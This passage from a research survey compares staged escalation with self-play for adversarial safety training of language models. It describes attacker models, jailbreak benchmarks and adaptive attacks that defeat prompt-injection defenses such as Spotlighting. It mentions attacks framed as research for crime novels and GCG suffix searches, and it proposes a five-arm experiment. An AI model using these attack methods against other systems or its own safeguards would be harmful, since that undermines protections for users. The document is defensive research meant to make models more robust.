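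The next table covers Qwen2.5-7B targets. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), trains separate attacker and defender models whose rewards need not be exact opposites. The last two columns give the results of Bullwinkel and colleagues with attackers of two sizes.

| Test | Before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks that worked | 18.8% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
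| WildJailbreak, attacks that worked | 85.9% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, attacks that worked | 39.3% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 95.6% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

AdvGame was the safest overall but refused many more harmless XSTest prompts. The larger attacker produced a safer target than the smaller one did, though that target also refused more harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Scores on four tests of general ability stayed within two points of the original model's.

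The Self-RedTeam column should be read with caution because Bullwinkel and colleagues took its figures from the AdvGame paper, while Liu and colleagues report much better results for the same base model, with 22.2% on DAN and 96.0% of harmless XSTest prompts answered. The new method's results come from one training run per attacker.

### What the ablation tests

Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the alternating training with three random seeds, with and without what they call the curriculum. The average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the curriculum and 32.1% without it. On DAN, it was 22.9% with the curriculum and 29.4% without it. The WildJailbreak results without the curriculum had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so one bad run could explain much of the difference on that benchmark.

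The ablation changes only the attacker's starting point. One attacker starts as an untrained model, and the other has already learned to write single prompts. Neither goes through the multi-turn stage. The second attacker has also had more training in total, against a different and stronger model. The result therefore supports giving the attacker a head start but doesn't test whether a sequence of stages helps.

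Giving the attacker a head start makes sense because it needs a target it can sometimes beat. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the target dominated when both models started untrained, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. *MAGIC* (2026) also describes training an attacker on examples before the alternating updates begin. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) approaches the problem from the target's side by giving more weight to tasks on which the target's results vary.

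Two other features of the method had similar effects. The average success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.4% when Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped normalizing each kind of reward separately, but only to 22.9% when they switched between the models at every step.

### Why attackers still become repetitive

The attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel, even though a changing target should push it to try new approaches. The researchers tried two remedies in runs against a frozen GPT-4.1. A bonus for less predictable words made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a stronger bonus produced incoherent text. The other remedy adjusted the training updates to stop word choice from becoming too predictable, and had almost no effect on variety or success.

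Even with the bonus, the attacker mostly moved between similar fictional and professional settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to favor new strategies, not just new words. They also suggest giving the attacker several sets of instructions, using a pool of targets, and adding outside jailbreaks to the target's training. The last option is probably the simplest, since it protects the target even if the attacker remains narrow.

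Their controlled comparison used only a frozen target, but Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found the same problem when both models were learning. Over 12 rounds, the attacker got 24 updates and the target 12. Tava used embeddings to measure how much attacks on the same harmful goal differed from one another. The final attackers in three runs kept 63%, 61% and 63% of the original variety, while their success rates against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

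In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, reaching 166% of its starting value in one case. A developer who checked only the first few updates could have concluded that self-play was making the attacker more inventive. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, after seeing that variety had fallen in all three runs, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall decline. No attacker was trained against a fixed target, so it is unclear whether self-play slowed the narrowing or made it worse.

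These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who compared attacks that started from many different requests, while Tava compared attacks on the same request. An attacker could vary its approach from one request to another and still repeat itself on each. The model in Self-RedTeam also reasons before it attacks, which appears to help.

In DACE, Yu and colleagues reward the attacker's choice of strategy directly. The attacker earns most for filling the least-used cells in a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 attack styles, with a larger bonus if the attack works. They report a broader range of strategies than earlier co-training methods achieved, and better resistance to unfamiliar attacks. But the attacker labels its own strategy, so it could earn the bonus by giving the same crime-novel request a different label. The labels therefore need an independent check, which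 Yu and colleagues carry out after training.

### Choosing between a plan and self-play

Self-play needs less human planning than a planned sequence of stages, but more computing. Self-RedTeam took 44 to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, though adding ordinary helpful answers to the training largely removed the difference in total time. Each of Tava's runs used a single GPU, so self-play is possible on a modest budget, but most developers could not afford the computing GPT-Red used. A planned sequence takes more staff time, and the team has to test each stage before training on it, but its attacks are easier to reuse because they don't depend on two models improving at the same pace.

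A plan also gives more control over coverage, since the publisher can reserve a stage for customers' addresses even if spoilers are easier to get. Self-play still requires choosing what to cover. OpenAI had to select the environments for GPT-Red, and the gaps that Wallace and colleagues name are areas where GPT-Red trained less.

Stability is harder to judge. A developer can stop and replace a planned stage that is too easy or too hard. But in self-play, one model can get so far ahead that the other stops learning, as nearly happened in the SEAS run with Qwen. A sensible safeguard is to pause updates to the stronger model until the weaker one catches up, and to bring back older opponents if it doesn't.

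Planned stages are also easier to audit, since the tests can stay the same throughout. The attacker's success rate during self-play is almost useless for comparing versions. A rate of 30% could mean that both models are excellent or that both are poor, and a steady rate could hide improvement in both. The publisher should save both models at regular intervals and test each saved attacker against each saved target, as Diao and colleagues did. It should also run attacks from outside the self-play loop, since two models trained only against each other can miss the same kinds of attack.

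## Testing staged escalation against repeated rounds

Staged escalation should make the target model more robust than the same amount of work in repeated rounds would, whether a team plans each stage or lets self-play set the difficulty. A fair test has to separate several explanations for any gain. Staging might find better attacks or put them in a better order, but the staged pipeline might also have had more attempts, training or tuning than the repeated rounds.

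### An experiment with five arms

Suppose the publisher starts with identical copies of the chatbot and trains each one differently. Each version of the procedure is an arm of the experiment:

1. Single collection: the attacker makes all its attempts against the original chatbot, which then trains once on everything the attacker found.
2. Repeated rounds: the attacker makes a fifth of its attempts and the chatbot trains on the successes. This happens five times with the same settings.
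3. Planned escalation: this also has five blocks of attempts and training, but the publisher raises the level before each new block, for example from direct questions to coursework.
4. Shuffled: a fresh copy of the original chatbot trains on the attacks saved from planned escalation, in random order.
5. Hard to easy: another fresh copy trains on the same saved attacks, starting with those from the last stage and ending with those from the first.

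| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Planned escalation and repeated rounds | Whether the plan helps at all |
| Repeated rounds and single collection | Whether it helps to update the target between batches of attacks |
| Shuffled and single collection | A discovery effect, since both train in one go but on different attacks |
| Planned escalation and shuffled | An ordering effect, since both train on the same attacks |
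| Planned escalation and hard to easy | Whether the order has to run from easy to hard |

In the discovery comparison, some of the discoveries from planned escalation may not be due to the plan, because repeated rounds also attack an updated chatbot at every stage. The publisher can check this with only one more training run, by pooling and shuffling the attacks from repeated rounds and training a fresh copy of the chatbot on them. If that copy is as robust as the one trained on the shuffled attacks from planned escalation, the plan led to no additional discoveries of value.

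In the ordering comparison, both arms need the same attack prompts and safe answers. A chatbot that writes its own safe answers may write better ones in later stages, so the publisher should save each prompt with its answer as originally written. If planned escalation resets the learning rate or replaces the DPO reference model after each stage, the shuffled arm should do so at the same points in training. Otherwise the comparison would measure the effects of these changes as well as the effect of order.

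If the hard-to-easy arm did as well as planned escalation and both beat the shuffled arm, rising difficulty couldn't explain the advantage. A likelier explanation would be that both keep similar attacks together.

### Matching the budget

Each arm that collects attacks might get 20,000 attempts, and every arm might get 5,000 training pairs and the same number of training steps. An arm with more attempts has more successes to train on and a better chance of finding something unusual. Planned escalation can easily exceed its share because the tests between stages also query the target, so those queries have to count toward the total. The test that Yin and colleagues run before a stage takes 1,800 attempts for each candidate model, and four such tests would use 7,200 of the 20,000 attempts.

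Counting finished prompts instead of queries can hide a much larger mismatch. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to produce one short suffix. Those 256,000 queries would be counted as a single attack.

The comparison should also account for the attacker's own training. In the ablation by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker's head start apparently came on top of the 300 steps of alternating training that every version had. A matched control would give the attacker without the head start the same amount of extra training. For the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained in three stages, the matched control would be an attacker trained directly against Terra with as many attempts as all three stages combined. More attempts might not have made direct training succeed, but this control would show whether they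 could.

Extra fine-tuning updates usually make the target model refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. If planned escalation had five full rounds of fine-tuning and single collection had only one, planned escalation could look safer just because its target had trained for longer. The target in the single-collection arm should therefore receive as many updates as the five stages combined, with the same share of harmless examples.

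The number of different attacks in the training data is harder to match, because finding more attacks is one way staging could help. Yun and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from every method, which tests whether the prompts are individually better. But suppose repeated rounds stopped finding new attacks after 2,000 successes, while planned escalation found 5,000. Training both targets on 2,000 attacks would leave out the advantage of finding more, and training each on all the attacks its method found would combine the effects of quality and quantity. The publisher can run both comparisons and report how many successes each method had.

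The number of judge calls affects the quality of the data. If staged escalation samples ten answers to each prompt to score its difficulty, it can also remove prompts that the judge flagged by mistake. Repeated rounds with one answer per prompt would keep more of those errors, so staged escalation would look better partly because its labels were cleaner.

The effort spent on tuning is easy to overlook. Kumar and colleagues tried one, three, five and seven stages and chose three, which was the most stable across their models. They sensibly used separate validation data for this, but the staged methods still had four chances to find a good setting. Repeated rounds should get as many, perhaps with different numbers of rounds. The comparison should also count the effort spent on sequences that fail. Yin and colleagues gained almost nothing from training against GPT-4o-mini and then Luna, and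 another team could go through several such failures before finding a sequence that works.

### When curricula help in general

Research outside safety suggests that order alone may have very little effect. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained image classifiers on a pool of images that grew over time, using thousands of easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orderings. On standard datasets, easy-to-hard order brought only marginal benefits and random order did just as well, so they concluded that any benefit came from the growing pool. But easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the labels were noisy.

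Safety fine-tuning is often short, and its labels come from imperfect judges, so curricula may well help. But this is a guess based on image classifiers, and the closest evidence from language models is mixed. With three training runs per model, Kumar and colleagues got the following average reductions in harmful answers compared with ordinary DPO.

| Method | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard order on every pass | 4.2 |
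| Three buckets, shuffled inside, with a moving reference | 4.5 |
| Growing pool, easy to hard, with a fixed reference | 9.7 |
| Staged-Competence, which combines the last two | 13.6 |

The growing pool looked like the weakest of the three simpler methods in the earlier single runs. In the new results, it achieved most of the full method's gain without changing the reference model, so changing the reference probably matters less than it seemed from the earlier figures. However, about two-thirds of the 9.7 points came from Qwen3, the model on which results for ordinary DPO also varied most between runs.

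Kumar and colleagues didn't test a growing pool filled at random, the control that proved decisive for Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur. If planned escalation uses a growing pool, the shuffled arm should use a pool that is the same size at every step but filled in random order.

### Testing against an attacker that adapts

A fixed set of attack prompts can make a target look far more robust than it is, although it would take the fewest resources to compare the five arms this way. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defense, with no tight limit on computing, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

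None of the methods was fundamentally new. One used gradients to choose the text, one trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and one ran an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed the changes. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defenses are meant to keep an agent focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted material. The benchmark's fixed attacks worked as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

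A third defense, RPO, is closer to red-teaming because it optimizes a protective prompt against attacks collected earlier. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these protective prompts. None of the 12 defenses, including three that trained the model itself on adversarial examples, held up against strong adaptive attacks.

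These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to break each one and tested the defenses on different benchmarks. But they checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error is unlikely to explain the result.

Yin and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. They tested a Qwen model trained with SecOPD, a method meant to make models resist adaptive prompt injection. A fixed attack succeeded in 3.6% of attempts and an untrained attacker in none. The attacker they had trained against Terra, but never against this Qwen model, succeeded in 49.0%. On AgentDojo, a second benchmark with 629 test cases, the fixed attack never succeeded against Luna, while an attacker trained only on tasks from the first benchmark succeeded in 41.7% of attempts.

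In the five-arm experiment, a fixed set would also favor whichever arm had trained on the most similar attacks. If the set contained many prompts about coursework, planned escalation might win because one of its stages covered coursework, even though a user with a different approach might get the murderer's name just as easily as before.

Strong adaptive attacks create the opposite difficulty. If an attacker with unlimited attempts can beat all five chatbots more than 90% of the time, its final success rate won't show which is the most robust. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether defenses could be broken, not how much effort it took. Effort is useful for comparing arms, so the publisher should record each attacker's success rate after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

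### What to test on each final target

The most important test is to train a new attacker against each final chatbot, with the same starting weights and the same number of attempts each time. The attacker shouldn't come from any of the arms, because that arm's chatbot would already have trained against it.

An untrained model may be a poor starting point for the attacker, because its complete failure against a target such as Luna could make the target look almost perfectly robust. The publisher could instead train one attacker on some unrelated chatbots, then continue training a separate copy against each final target.

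The next test uses held-out attack methods and harms. Before anyone has seen a result, the publisher might choose translated requests as the method and insults as the harm, and keep both out of every arm, including the examples that the attacker starts from. A category that is rare in the training data, but not absent, is a weaker test. Kumar and colleagues grouped prompts by type of harm, and the types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 39% of the test prompts. On these types, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% with ordinary DPO to 7.5% with Staged-Competence, and on the more common types it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%.

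They emphasize that the rare types had the larger drop in points, but the two drops are almost the same in proportion, at about 75% and 73%. This is still encouraging, since the method's benefit didn't shrink where the training data was thin. But the targets had seen at least some examples of every type, so the result is little evidence about harms missing from the training data.

Every final chatbot should also be tested on the attacks saved from all earlier stages and rounds, across all arms. These tests will show whether a chatbot has forgotten defenses it learned earlier, but they shouldn't decide which arm wins because the attack sets are fixed.

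The publisher needs to measure over-refusal and general ability, and to set limits for both before the experiment starts. If the chatbot trained with planned escalation blocks a share of attacks that is four percentage points higher, but also refuses a share of harmless questions that is six points higher, greater caution could explain the whole gain. One solution is to save several versions of each chatbot during training and compare versions that refuse about the same share of harmless validation prompts.

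All these tests should use the same settings, including the target's reasoning level. The attacker trained against Terra beat 48.4% of test cases within ten attempts when Terra used little reasoning and 43.6% when it used a lot. That gap of nearly five points could easily exceed the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose the publisher tests each arm with 400 attack prompts, and 12% succeed after repeated rounds but only 8% after planned escalation. The standard error of the difference is

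√(0.12 × 0.88/400 + 0.08 × 0.92/400) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 8.1 points, so the result narrowly fails to rule out that the plan made no difference.

Using the same 400 prompts on both chatbots makes the comparison more precise. The success rates of 12% and 8% correspond to 48 and 32 successful prompts. If 16 prompts succeed against both chatbots, 32 succeed against only the first and 16 against only the second, and the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.7 points. But many of an attacker's prompts may be variations on one idea, which makes the sample less informative. With 100 ideas, four versions of each and a correlation of 0.3 between the results for versions of the same idea, 400 prompts provide about as much information as 210 independent ones.

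None of this accounts for luck in training. The same procedure produces a somewhat different chatbot each time, depending on the random seed. Suppose the true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. This is a moderate assumption, since the spread in the ablation by Bullwinkel and colleagues ranged from 0.5 to 16.9 points, depending on the test and the version. With n runs per arm, each tested on its own 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference in points is

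√((2 × 3² + 2.1²)/n).

| Runs per arm | Standard error | 95% interval for a measured difference of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | Not available, because one run can't reveal the spread |
| 3 | 2.7 | −3.6 to 11.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | −0.9 to 8.9 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 7.1 |

The intervals are especially wide with few runs because the publisher must also estimate the spread from those runs. If the true difference were 4 points, three runs per arm would detect it only about one time in five, and ten runs about 70% of the time. Adding prompts helps much less than adding runs. With three runs, testing each chatbot on 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would only reduce the standard error from 2.7 to 2.5.

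A new run should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for attacks. Training ten chatbots on the same collection of attacks would show how much fine-tuning varies, but not whether the search was lucky. Attack results also vary by chance. Kumar and colleagues trained three models per method but ran each attack only once on each model, so they could not measure this variation.

Ten runs per arm is a large experiment, but it is feasible with small models. Kumar and colleagues used 45 trained models with 8 or 9 billion parameters in their main experiments, which took 450 to 600 GPU-hours, including evaluation. Collecting the attacks would add to this. One run of Active Attacks took about 24 hours, so at that scale, ten runs for each of the three arms that collect attacks would take around 700 hours.

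The other two arms reuse the planned attacks, so the publisher can train two more chatbots on each of the ten collections, one with the attacks in shuffled order and one with them ordered from hard to easy. Comparing chatbots within each collection removes much of the variation due to chance in the search, so the ordering comparisons may need fewer runs.

### What existing studies compared

| Study | What got harder or broader | Target trained? | Control | Held-out tests |
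|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRT, Jiang and colleagues | Concealment, as the attacker learned | No | Other attack methods, and MART's rule for selecting data | Models not attacked in training, but the test prompts also tracked progress |
| CHASE, Markasserithodi and colleagues | The attacker's rewrites, with no planned levels | Yes | The untrained target, and one trained on PAIR attacks | Five attack methods |
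| Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues | The range of harms, as patches removed easy attacks | Yes | The same attacker against an unchanged target | Only attacks from the methods under comparison |
| Climbing the Hill, Yin and colleagues | The robustness of the attacker's opponents | No | Direct training and other sequences | New tasks, new models and a second benchmark |
| Staged-Competence, Kumar and colleagues | The difficulty of the target's training pairs | Yes | The same pairs in shuffled order | Three public benchmarks and five attacks |
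| GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues | The opponents, through self-play | Yes | Earlier OpenAI models | Some datasets and all agentic coding tasks |
| Learning to Attack and Defend, Bullwinkel and colleagues | The attacker's training, from single prompts to self-play | Yes | An attacker without the head start | Four public safety benchmarks |

None of these seven studies compares planned escalation with repeated rounds at an equal total budget. Yun and colleagues come close to comparing repeated rounds with a single collection. They report that periodically patching the target also strengthened attackers trained with REINFORCE and PPO, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on their own attacker. However, their patches don't follow a plan. Kumar and colleagues compare difficulty orderings but don't include a hard-to-easy condition.

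The ablation by Bullwinkel and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares attacks with and without the attacker's head start. The table gives the average attack success rates over three runs, with standard errors calculated from the spreads they report.

| Test | With head start | Without | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
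| WildJailbreak | 21.8% | 32.1% | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| DAN | 22.9% | 29.4% | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9% | 3.1% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With three runs on each side, a difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the four differences is that large, and the largest, on WildJailbreak, is only as big as its standard error. All four are in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging, but they come from the same six trained targets, so they aren't independent. The targets answered 95.6% of harmless XSTest prompts with the head start and 96.9% without it, a gap too small to explain the safety results.

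The length of training may also have mattered. In the main run that Bullwinkel and colleagues show, the two models' rewards settled after around 500 steps, but the ablation stopped at 300. The attacker without the head start may have needed more time to become useful. If so, the ablation measured how quickly the two versions improved, and the gap between them might have narrowed with more training.

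### When to pay for staging

A team can put off most of the cost until it has reason to think that repeated rounds are falling short:

1. Start with repeated rounds and train a fresh attacker against each new version of the target. Continue while that attacker's success rate keeps falling and over-refusal stays within its limit.
2. When progress stops, bring in attacks from people and from an attacker trained on other models. If these rarely work either, there is little reason to pay for staging.
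3. If the outside attacks work but the pipeline's own attacker can't find anything similar, stage the attacker's training. Easier opponents are the best-supported choice when it hardly ever succeeds. Raise one setting at a time, so that any gain has a clear cause.
4. If the attacker finds plenty of working attacks but the target isn't becoming more robust, leave the attacker alone. Try a different training order on the saved attacks, which requires no new search.
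5. Before making the change permanent, compare it with repeated rounds at an equal budget. Fix the number of runs and the smallest worthwhile gain in advance.

Suppose the publisher decides that staging is worth its cost only if it raises the share of attacks blocked by at least 4 percentage points. With ten runs per arm and the spread assumed earlier, the 95% interval is the measured gain plus or minus about 3.2 points. A measured gain of zero would rule out a gain of 4 points, and the publisher should go back to repeated rounds. A measured gain of 2 points would be inconclusive, and the publisher would have to decide whether to spend money on more runs or on more red-teaming.

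Results from the other arms can justify dropping part of the work. If the chatbot trained on the staged attacks in shuffled order is as robust as the one from planned escalation, the publisher can keep searching in stages and stop sorting the training data. If shuffled attacks from repeated rounds work just as well, the publisher can drop the staged search too. If planned escalation blocks more attacks only by exceeding the limit on over-refusal, the publisher should reject that version, because it would too often refuse readers who want to discuss a crime novel.
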